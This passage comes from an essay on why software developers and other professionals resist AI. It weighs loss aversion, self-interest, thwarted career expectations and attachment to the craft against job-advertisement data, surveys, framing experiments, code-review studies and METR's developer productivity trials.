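Here y is an outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the logarithm of the number of job advertisements. α allows for permanent differences between occupations, and δ for changes that affect all of them at once. D is the share of workers likely to use AI, which Hartley and colleagues predicted from the occupation's exposure. Post is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. If AI reduced vacancies, β would be negative.

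After ChatGPT's release, an occupation with predicted use ten percentage points higher had 2.7 percent fewer job advertisements, relative to other occupations. Its workers' monthly chance of becoming unemployed was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the effect on people leaving the workforce.

The results on layoffs are less conclusive than Hartley and colleagues suggest when they conclude that their findings rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. The range of plausible effects extends to an increase of 0.37 percentage points in the monthly layoff rate, which is normally about 1.1 percent. If everyone faced the same risk, an increase of that size would raise the share of workers who became unemployed at least once in two years from about 23 to 30 percent.

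Hartley and colleagues did find a clear effect when they used Anthropic's measure of exposure, which largely reflects how people actually use AI. In that version of the test, advertisements fell by 11 percent for each ten points of predicted use. They give this result less weight because companies already under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI faster. Their main test combined workers of all ages, so it could miss a fall in hiring that mainly affects young workers.

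### A forecast that has not come due

Past layoffs can't show whether these fears are mistaken. Hartley and colleagues first asked about job loss in 2025, so the earliest two-year forecasts run until 2027, and those from March 2026 run until March 2028. Their job advertisement data end in February 2025 and their unemployment data in November 2025. For the average forecast to prove accurate, though, job losses to AI would have to speed up a lot. Dixon's 3 percent over about three and a half years is less than 1 percent a year, while a 20 percent chance over two years is about 10 percent a year.

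Forecasters expect change because AI is improving quickly at software work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or roughly tenfold a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A worker who fears losing their job by 2028 may simply expect this trend to continue.

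AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily mean fewer developers. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argue that AI speeds up mainly the building. They think greater ability alone won't automate the rest. Bessen also expects companies to need people for the near future to design products and check that the software does what it should. These are forecasts too. If AI learned to do most of the deciding and checking, output per developer could grow much faster than demand for software, and the number of jobs would fall even though it has grown so far.

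### Which explanation fits whom

Senior developers whose pay has held have no large loss of income to resent yet. If they resist AI, they are most likely worried about losing income later, distressed by bad news about it, or unhappy with changes to the work itself. The pay data can't separate these reasons, because all three can arise without a pay cut. Some senior developers also have a financial reason to welcome AI, since companies are offering higher pay to people who can direct it. One who has had a raise, expects to keep it, and still opposes AI is more likely to be defending their craft or their control over the work.

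Disappointed expectations best explain resistance among juniors who never got the job they expected. They have no developer's salary to defend, and most have had little chance to practise the craft professionally. A measure of status discordance could capture their disappointment, because a job in a shop scores far below one in software. Juniors already in work may also worry about their prospects. Hale (2026), in *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'*, reports a study in which junior workers feared for their long-term careers. A junior with a job and normal pay may fear never becoming a senior, and that fear involves both self-interest and a threatened expectation.

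Loss aversion fits displaced workers best, because they can measure their loss against a salary they received. If it drives their resistance, that resistance should fade as they get used to a lower income. Self-interest fits too, but only if they think limits on AI would help them get a similar job again. Much may also depend on what their employer told them, because a company that blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons gives its former staff a grievance against AI that they would not otherwise have had.

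## Do predicted losses make professionals oppose AI?

Most established developers have kept their jobs and pay, so if lost income turns them against AI, it is mostly income they expect to lose. An ordinary survey can't easily show that this expectation came before their opposition, because developers who dislike AI for other reasons may also be quicker to believe gloomy forecasts about it. Researchers therefore run experiments that show a prediction about AI to a randomly chosen group, then compare that group's views with those of people who didn't see it.

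### Threats to a person's own job

Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig ran the experiment closest to the developer's situation. In *What If You See It?* (unpublished, 2025), they showed workers a video of an AI language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. They don't give the number of workers or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much the videos mattered.

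*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2022, Gallego and colleagues told people about the risks of new technology and found more support for slowing it down, but not for compensating those it harms. This preference makes financial sense for a high earner. Unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of the developer's $180,000 salary, and the developer would pay higher taxes to fund them, while a limit on AI might save the whole salary. But a developer who cares about writing code would also prefer the limit, because benefits don't bring back the work. Researchers therefore can't use a preference for restrictions over redistribution to distinguish self-interest or loss aversion from attachment to the craft.

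Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested more directly whether people want AI regulation to protect themselves. If they do, they should react most to news about their own type of job. The study gave people news about how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar jobs that involve thinking, and compared them with a placebo group. On average, the news made only a modest difference. But people who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the news about AI, and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

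The study randomly assigned the news people read but not their knowledge of technology, so something associated with that knowledge, such as education, could explain the stronger reaction. Even so, software developers know far more about technology than most people, so the general public's average reaction may understate theirs.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh studied a representative sample of the American workforce. They report that how likely people think they are to lose their job to automation affects both their views on redistribution and their intention to join a union. The redistribution finding conflicts with Anelli and colleagues' result, and the reason is unclear. The union finding matters more here because joining a union is a step from disliking a technology towards resisting it.

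### Threats to jobs in general

Battiston and colleagues' own experiment is much larger, but it concerns the whole economy rather than participants' jobs. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictional politician, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

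Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could support one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the difference in percentage points from people who read no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
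| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8, not statistically significant |

The pessimistic statement clearly raised demand for intervention, which was already 64 percent among people who read no statement. The effect was largest in Italy, at 10.8 points, compared with 6.3 in the United States and a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany. But the statement contained a policy promise as well as a prediction, so some readers may have wanted intervention because a politician had just offered it rather than because the forecast worried them.

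The forecast also did not seem to make people more worried about their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked all participants how likely they were to lose their job to automation or AI within five years, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. They conclude that people were thinking more about society's losses than their own. Consistent with this, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65, most of whom no longer earn a salary that AI could cut.

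People commonly worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In a survey of over 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, 24 percent called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42 percent called it a threat to the availability or quality of jobs more broadly (*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*). In an earlier experiment by Colombe Ladreit, a message about automation made people more anxious about American jobs but not about their own occupations. The message also made them less likely to support nationalist policies, which suggests that some people had been blaming trade or immigration for losses that machines had caused.

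These experiments therefore provide little evidence about loss aversion. People who think AI will put others out of work may want to restrict it out of sympathy, or from fear of living in a poorer and angrier country, even though their own expected pay has not fallen.

A more alarming forecast may not change that either. In a study for the *Journal of Politics*, Menon and Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. They drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events more concretely than distant ones, so a closer date should make the threat feel more real. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read about rapid progress predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and the policies they wanted hardly changed. When Menon and Zhang combined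 the groups that had read different dates, they found a modest rise in concern about unemployment.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, news hurts only if it changes what a person expects. These readers' economic outlook barely changed, so the result doesn't count against the model. It suggests that a single reading of another forecast is unlikely to create the sense of loss that the first explanation depends on.

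### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger and colleagues let people find out for themselves what AI could do. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts, through the polling company YouGov. Everyone improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

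Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to the technology. Instead, users were no more worried about being replaced, more likely to see AI as good for themselves and society, and less likely to want the government to limit its use. But they favoured more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the political left.

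Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to benefit personally but realised that others might suffer. They worked out this explanation afterwards, so it needs a separate test. The sample may also have been unusually open to AI, because everyone in it had already signed up for ChatGPT when most people had not.

The results may differ from those of Anelli and colleagues' videos because AI in the British experiment helped people finish a task that was still theirs, while the videos showed it doing their main task without them. A developer learns something different about their future from getting help with an email than from watching AI write a whole program. ChatGPT in 2023 could do much less by itself than current systems can, so the British experiment might produce more fear if it were repeated now.

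### From opinion to action

In Battiston and colleagues' survey, almost 43 percent of participants said they would support a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one on the website. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which probably put some people off. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table are on willingness to sign.

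The pessimistic statement's effect on willingness to sign is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. But the experiment rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the effect on demand for intervention.

We would expect a gap like this if people act out of self-interest. One signature hardly changes a law's chance of passing, so even people who would benefit from the law can leave signing to others, just as workers can leave paying union dues to others. Uncertainty may widen the gap, because people who read the balanced statement became more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign anything. Someone who has just read that AI could either increase or reduce the number of jobs might reasonably want the government to act without knowing what to ask for.

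The effects on opinion were also short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Loss aversion predicts that opposition will fade as people get used to bad news, but the respondents may simply have forgotten what they read. Professionals who hear predictions of losses every week from managers, newspapers and colleagues may react differently.

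### How developers use AI, and how many do it for show

Few developers refuse to use AI. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found that 85 percent of developers used at least one AI tool for work and that 9 percent had not brought AI into their work at all. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that the use of AI agents at work had risen sharply in a year, although 82 percent of respondents worried about the agents' accuracy and security.

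According to Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, half of the 1,000 developers in a five-country survey used AI mainly to show managers that they were adopting it. Adaptavist, a software consultancy, ran the survey and published the results in October 2026. The table gives some of the other answers.

| Statement | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal measure of performance | 58% |
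| I use AI more often than necessary to meet the company's expectations | 52% |
| The company judges me on how much I use AI, not on the quality of my work | 47% |
| I would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely | 41% |
| AI makes software development less enjoyable | 40% |
| I worry about losing my job if I don't use AI | 37% |
| I would rid the world of AI | 33% |

Adaptavist advises companies on how developers work and argues that companies should stop measuring AI use, so the results suit its business. The question about ridding the world of AI was also hypothetical, with no consequences for respondents, and some may have been venting frustration.

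Among mid-career and experienced developers, 44 percent would remove AI agents and 40 percent would rid the world of AI. The averages for all developers were 41 and 33 percent, so early-career developers must have been less hostile. Yet anxiety about long-term careers varied little, from 52 percent of early-career developers to 57 percent of experienced ones. If disappointed expectations were the main cause of hostility, early-career developers should have been at least as hostile as the rest, since they have lost the most opportunities. The pattern fits the other three explanations better, because experienced developers have higher salaries to lose and have spent more years writing code by hand. But Adaptavist surveyed working developers, which leaves out graduates who never got a job in software.

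Developers also seem to be getting less out of AI than they were. In a survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Only 28 percent noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI (InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026)). AI improved a great deal over that year, so the tools probably didn't cause the drop. Developers may have exaggerated their savings in the earlier survey, or employers may have filled the saved hours with more work.

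### Confident, shaken and overworked

In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked people across the technology industry how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. They ran the survey for Rachitsky's newsletter, which offers some subscribers free AI tools and may attract people who already like AI.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified: I can do more, and better | 49.0% |
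| Redefined: my role is changing, neither clearly for better nor worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilised: I'm less sure where I stand | 13.9% |
| Diminished: I seem less needed or less valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

Segal and Rachitsky found that only 19 percent of people felt destabilised or diminished, and more than a quarter did not see the change as clearly good or bad. This is a less even split than the one they describe, in which half the workforce is amplified and the other half shaken. Most people (77 percent) chose at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI.

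The answers to this question predicted people's optimism about their careers better than role, seniority and company size combined. This doesn't establish the fourth explanation, which suggests that a threatened professional identity makes people pessimistic. "Less valuable" could refer to a person's standing or to their market price, and someone already gloomy about their career might choose that answer under either meaning.

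Only 22 percent worried about losing their job to AI, while 51 percent worried about having to do more for the same pay and 46 percent worried about getting stuck at a pace they couldn't keep up. In Adaptavist's survey, 60 percent of developers said their employers already expected more from them with fewer resources because of AI.

Working longer hours for the same salary is a cut in hourly pay that payroll records don't show. If the developer on $180,000 works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, they earn about $94 an hour. At 50 hours a week, they earn $75 an hour, or 20 percent less. A developer who sees their salary as fair pay for a certain amount of effort could feel this as a loss. Experiments with questions only about salaries or redundancy would not detect it.

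### Why are high earners more hopeful?

Although high earners have the most pay to lose, they may be less likely than low earners to oppose AI. Semafor reports that in an August 2026 Ipsos poll commissioned by the liberal campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten American workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000. White-collar workers, who tend to earn more, were also more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs.

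Justice Research Group surveyed just over 2,500 working-class voters for the campaign organisation Working Families Power and found that 73 percent worried that AI would lead to job losses in the United States (Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*). However, the question was about the country, and people of all kinds are more pessimistic about the country than about themselves.

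Self-interest can explain high earners' hope about AI if they expect it to raise their pay, as it may for senior developers. Loss aversion would predict hostility only among high earners who expect their pay to fall below their reference point, and the poll doesn't identify them.

Control offers another explanation, since highly paid people often decide how their team will use AI. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, included an experiment on what would improve people's views of automation. The prospect of a financial reward improved them, but the prospect of more say in how the technology was used did not. This is some evidence for self-interest over control, at least among workers in general. But professionals may value control more than most, and many workers may have doubted that their employer would listen to them.

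In the same survey, more education sometimes went with more negative views of automation, which fits poorly with the idea that professionals are simply more hopeful. Education and income usually go together, but graduates in badly paid jobs have the education without the income. If the second explanation is right, these graduates should be especially bitter. Pollsters would have to report the attitudes of low-income graduates separately to test this.

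However, six in ten high earners do not expect AI to improve their jobs, and many of them probably use it anyway.

### Using AI while opposing it

Competition can make people adopt a technology they would all prefer to do without. Suppose the developer and a colleague compete for raises, and AI makes each faster. If both use it, the company needs less of their time and pays them less. The table shows invented figures for the developer's salary in each case. The colleague faces the same choice.

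| | Colleague doesn't use AI | Colleague uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't use AI | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| Developer uses AI | $190,000 | $165,000 |

Whatever the colleague does, the developer earns more by using AI. The same is true for the colleague, so both use it and earn $165,000, which is $15,000 less than if neither did. Both would therefore vote for a rule that stopped everyone from using AI, but they will keep using it every day until there is one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar problem with work data, where each worker who sells theirs weakens the bargaining position of the rest.

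Loss aversion strengthens both the incentive to use AI and the incentive to oppose it. With the earlier values (η = 1 and λ = 2) and present pay of $180,000 as the reference point, a developer scores 90, in thousands, as the only one without AI and 135 if they use it too. The reward for using AI is therefore 45, instead of 15 from the money alone. The benefit of a ban also rises from 15 to 45, since the developer would score 180 if neither used AI. Widespread use of AI among well-paid people is thus not evidence that they aren't loss-averse.

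Only attachment to the craft would lead someone to refuse AI when others use it. The developer would do so if they valued writing code by hand at more than $15,000 a year. JetBrains's figure of 9 percent who don't use AI at all suggests that few developers are willing or able to give up that much. But developers who use some AI may still write some code by hand, so the figure can't show how many would give up some income to keep doing so.

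Adaptavist's question about removing AI agents from the workforce is close to a question about a rule for everyone, because the removal would apply to competitors too. If 41 percent would remove agents and 85 percent of developers use AI, at least 26 percent use AI and would also remove agents. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from surveys of different people, and one survey covered agents while the other covered AI tools of any kind.

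Pressure from managers could produce the same combination without any competition between colleagues. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask developers whether they would use less AI if their employer didn't mind but their colleagues kept using it as much as before. Those who say yes are mainly responding to their employer, while those who would use less only if everyone else did too are responding to competition.

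If the competition account is right, workers should begin to oppose AI once they can make an agreement that binds everyone. Such an agreement is hard to reach when their interests differ. *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), a study of 50 creative workers, describes very different views of AI even among people with similar jobs. The technology industry is divided too. In one survey, 41 percent of developers would remove AI agents from the workforce, while in another, 49 percent of technology workers of all kinds felt amplified by AI. An agreement at one company would also do little good if its competitors kept using AI. The West Coast dockworkers could bargain over machines partly because their union covered every port on the coast.

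### Separating the framing from the facts

None of these experiments varies only whether people see the same income change as a gain or a loss. Battiston and colleagues used statements with different predictions and different promised policies. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 American and British managers videos about either AI's benefits for productivity or its potential to replace workers, so the facts presented also differed. A person who cares only about money could respond differently to each statement or video.

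A better experiment would recruit well-paid professionals and give each the same three figures. For the developer, these could be a present salary of $180,000 and two forecasts of that salary in five years if employers adopt AI, an old one of $160,000 and a new one of $170,000. One group would then read that the new forecast is $10,000 below present pay, and the other that it is $10,000 above the old forecast. All participants would say how strongly they supported legal limits on AI, and could donate part of their study payment to a campaign for such limits.

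The researchers would also have to ask people, before and after they read the forecast, what they expected to earn. If the two groups ended up expecting different salaries, the wording would have changed their beliefs about the facts, and a difference in their opposition would not prove a framing effect.

A clear difference between the groups would show that the wording had moved the reference point, but it would not establish loss aversion, because the move would also affect someone without loss aversion (λ = 1). To measure λ, researchers would also have to vary the forecast, giving half of each group a new forecast of $165,000 instead of $170,000. The table shows how the developer would score each version, in thousands, if η = 1 and λ = 2.

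| The wording compares the forecast with | $170,000 | $165,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pay of $180,000 | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| The old forecast of $160,000 | 180 | 170 | 10 |

Losing another $5,000 matters one and a half times as much when the developer is already below the reference point. If λ were 1, the difference would be 10 in both rows, although the scores in the first row would still be lower. If the developer cared only about the money, the wording would have no effect, and the difference would be 5 in both rows.

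Suppose the lower forecast raised support for legal limits by 7.5 percentage points in the first row and by 5 points in the second, with about half of people supporting limits overall. Researchers would need about 50,000 professionals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between those two effects from yes-or-no answers. They would need far fewer if they asked for answers on a finer scale and gave each person several different forecasts, but they should keep the wording the same across each person's forecasts so that nobody notices what the experiment is comparing.

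## Does fear of loss distort judgement about the technology?

A developer who wants legal limits on AI may understand the technology well. Loss aversion affects how much a bad outcome matters to a person, not how likely they think it is. Two developers could agree that they have a 20 percent chance of a $20,000 pay cut, and the one with the higher λ would still oppose AI more strongly. Neither would be wrong about AI unless they also held a false belief about it, such as that AI-written code is full of security flaws when it isn't.

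Fear could distort judgement in either direction. A worried developer might underrate AI because it is comforting to think that a machine can't do the job, or might overrate it and expect to be out of work within a year. Anyone who says that fear distorts judgement should therefore say in which direction.

### Judging the coder and judging the code

Researchers can separate dislike from misjudgement by showing people the same work under different labels. Gai and colleagues had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company review identical Python code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. According to Dataconomy (2025), the label lowered the author's average competence rating from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. Ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly.

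The lower rating for competence may be reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of the author's own skill if AI wrote part of it. But that doesn't explain why the rating fell by 0.83 points for women and only 0.41 for men.

The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a similar experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98 percent of whom used AI to write code. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, but giving the author a junior job title lowered both ratings. Engineers who use AI every day also have salaries to lose, so unfamiliarity may explain the penalty better than fear of losing income. However, some of the engineers may have missed the AI label, and most of the researchers work for Microsoft,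 which sells AI coding tools.

A label can also change which piece of work people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one and AI the other, and let them choose again. Most ignored the label, but those who switched tended to move towards the supposedly human fix, and some admitted bias. Nearly all the participants were students with no professional salary to protect, so people can evidently be prejudiced against AI's work without having much to lose from it.

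### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more or less strictly depending on which conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted a different answer.

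Suppose the developer watches an AI system write a working payment page. They recall an AI-written bug that took a week to fix, and that a demonstration proves little about everyday use. Both points are valid, but the developer is biased if they would have recalled neither while watching a demonstration of a tool they liked.

Kunda stresses that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the evidence is strong. Having a stake in the outcome should therefore distort forecasts more than observations. Predicting whether AI will be able to run a whole software project in five years leaves much more room for interpretation than checking whether a program passes its tests today.

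People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement to others, but in the experiments Kunda reviews, this expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the evidence. A company testing an AI tool could therefore ask its developers and managers to agree, before the trial begins, on how they will judge it. In one experiment, however, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

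Motivated reasoning is also hard to prove. Kunda describes an objection from the 1970s that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. A developer who has seen a dozen heavily advertised tools fail would have good reason to doubt the next one even if their salary were guaranteed.

### Deciding not to look

A person can also avoid unwelcome information altogether. Economists call this active avoidance if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Kőszegi and Rabin show why a loss-averse person might do this without deceiving themselves.

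Suppose the developer's salary in five years is equally likely to be $200,000 or $160,000, and nothing they do can change it. They could read a forecast now that has a probability q of being right. Reading it might raise hopes that the real salary then dashes, but it would also reduce the surprise later, when news hurts more. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the developer is better off reading it only if:

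γ < 2q − 1

If γ, the weight on news about the future, is 0.5, the forecast must be right more than 75 percent of the time. The table shows the average balance of felt gains and losses, in thousands, with the usual values of η = 1 and λ = 2.

| Forecast | Average balance |
|---|---|
| None | −10.0 |
| Right 60% of the time | −10.6 |
| Right 75% of the time | −10.0 |
| Right 90% of the time | −7.6 |
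| Always right | −5.0 |

A loss-averse developer therefore has only a weak motive to avoid vague predictions about AI and welcome a definitive one. The developer loses only 0.6 points by reading the 60 percent forecast, so it would be worth reading if it improved a decision about retraining or changing jobs by more than about $600. The model also implies that people who have just had a large piece of bad news, such as developers who have read an alarming headline, may want to read more small items of news, because each can only make the loss a little larger or smaller.

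Skipping the forecast also leaves a developer with rational expectations uninformed but not biased, since they still think the two salaries are equally likely. Explaining a comforting but false belief requires a different assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin cite models in which people can choose what to believe, and weigh the comfort of an optimistic belief against the bad decisions it leads to.

### What tax advisors believe about their own jobs

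Some of the best evidence on how professionals judge a threat to their own field comes from *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), a survey of 1,736 German tax advisors conducted between November 2024 and April 2025. The researchers asked what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated, and compared the answers with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

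| Occupation | Official estimate | Share of advisors who guessed lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

The advisors underrated the threat of automation to clerks' jobs as well as their own. Nearly all of them rated their own job as harder to automate than the official estimate did, which looks like denial. But fear for their own income can't explain the error about clerks, because most of the advisors were self-employed and could profit from automating clerks' work.

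The official estimates may also be a poor standard for judging professionals' answers. They measure what could technically be automated, and they count every core task equally, however long it takes. If the automatable 62 percent of an advisor's tasks fill only 40 percent of the working day, an advisor who answers 40 percent has correctly estimated the share of working time that could be automated.

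Brüll and colleagues then showed randomly selected advisors some of the official figures. Those who saw all four raised their estimates by an average of 13.1 percentage points for clerks and 9.1 points for tax advisors. The figures led people to give their earlier beliefs less weight when estimating for clerks and assistants, and to a lesser extent for auditors, but there was no clear sign of this for tax advisors. People may resist bad news about their own job, or they may trust their own knowledge of it more than an official's.

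The pattern extends beyond tax advisors. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, found that workers on average underestimated the risk of automation in their own occupation, especially in the occupations at greatest risk. This too could happen without denial. If everyone guessed 50 percent, people in jobs with a true risk of 80 percent would underestimate it, and people in jobs with a risk of 20 percent would overestimate it. When the researchers told workers the risk for their occupation, they became more worried about their careers and more willing to retrain, so they were open to the information.

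Denial also fits poorly with Hartley and colleagues' finding that Americans who use AI at work fear for their jobs more than those who don't.

### Developers who thought AI was helping

Developers in a well-known trial made the opposite mistake to denial, believing AI sped up their work when it slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own software projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, an error of almost 40 percentage points.

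The slowdown has probably ended, because the tools have improved a lot since early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

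Those figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that the experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much.

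Developers' expectations also had some predictive value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 12 percent speedup on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

People may still exaggerate how much AI helps. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026, the typical respondent said AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. This could mean that a warning makes people more accurate, or that METR's staff have become too sceptical.

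The trial doesn't rule out that professionals' interests affect their judgement. Developers might overrate AI because they find it reassuring to believe they are unusually good at using it. But if motivated reasoning can explain both overrating and underrating AI, neither mistake is good evidence of motivated reasoning.

### People who stand to gain

Executives, vendors and investors, by contrast, have a stake in the technology succeeding. The German tax advisors who learned that their staff's work was easier to automate expected higher revenue and profits, but hardly any growth in wages. An executive who has promised savings from AI will look foolish if the savings don't appear, and a vendor's income depends on customers believing the product works.

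*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds that vendors and users kept reporting large gains while independent trials were finding a slowdown or weak effects. Some of the vendors' figures count the code changes engineers complete, which measures output rather than its value. The review also describes data from 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

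A manager who counts finished changes and a developer who counts bugs could disagree about AI even if both have their facts right, because each may pay most attention to the numbers that affect them.

### When to discount an objection

People who favour AI sometimes dismiss professionals' objections with an argument like this:

1. Developers who object to AI-written code stand to lose income because of it.
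2. People who stand to lose from something tend to judge it too harshly.
3. We should therefore discount their objections.

If "discount" means treating the objections as false, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Fear of losing their job may be a developer's only reason for calling an AI tool unsafe, but the tool may still be unsafe.

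The argument is sound if "discount" means giving less weight to the developer's word and the second premise is true of the people in question. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a tool has serious security flaws, and asks someone who has tested it. The table shows invented figures for how often each person would call the tool flawed.

| Who tested it | Says "flawed" when it is | Says "flawed" when it isn't | Chance of flaws if they say "flawed" | Chance of flaws if they say "safe" |
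|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Developer who fears for their job | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Vendor's salesperson | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

The developer's warning raises the manager's estimate that the tool is unsafe from 50 to 60 percent, instead of to 80. It never lowers the estimate, because even a worthless warning is no evidence that the tool is safe. In this example, a statement against the speaker's interest is as convincing as a neutral expert's, so the manager should take notice when a worried developer calls the tool safe or a salesperson admits that it is flawed.

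None of this applies to evidence that the manager can check. If the developer supplies a line of text that makes the program reveal other people's passwords, anyone can type it in and see what happens, and the developer's salary makes no difference. The manager should still ask how the developer found the example. Someone who searched 10,000 lines of AI-written code to find one bad flaw has proved that the flaw exists, but not that the AI makes more flaws than people do. The manager would need fair samples of AI-written and human-written code to judge that.

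Many objections are more than opinion but less than proof. For example, a warning that AI-written code will be hard to maintain in five years rests partly on examples and partly on experience. It is hard to find a well-informed judge without a stake, because the people who know the work best usually earn a living from it. A manager can instead ask developers and vendors for specific predictions, such as how many hours a program will take to maintain next year, and record whose predictions were right.

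Experts can be biased too. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan cites research in which expert scientists at least sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked the result. He also warns that motivated reasoning can lead us to see it only in people who disagree with us. Anyone who discounts developers' warnings because of their salaries should therefore also be skeptical of promises from executives, who have bonuses at stake.

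### The reversal test

An objection may also come from a preference for whatever exists now. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this status quo bias, using the debate over whether to enhance human intelligence as their example. To apply it to a developer, suppose that AI writes 30 percent of a company's code:

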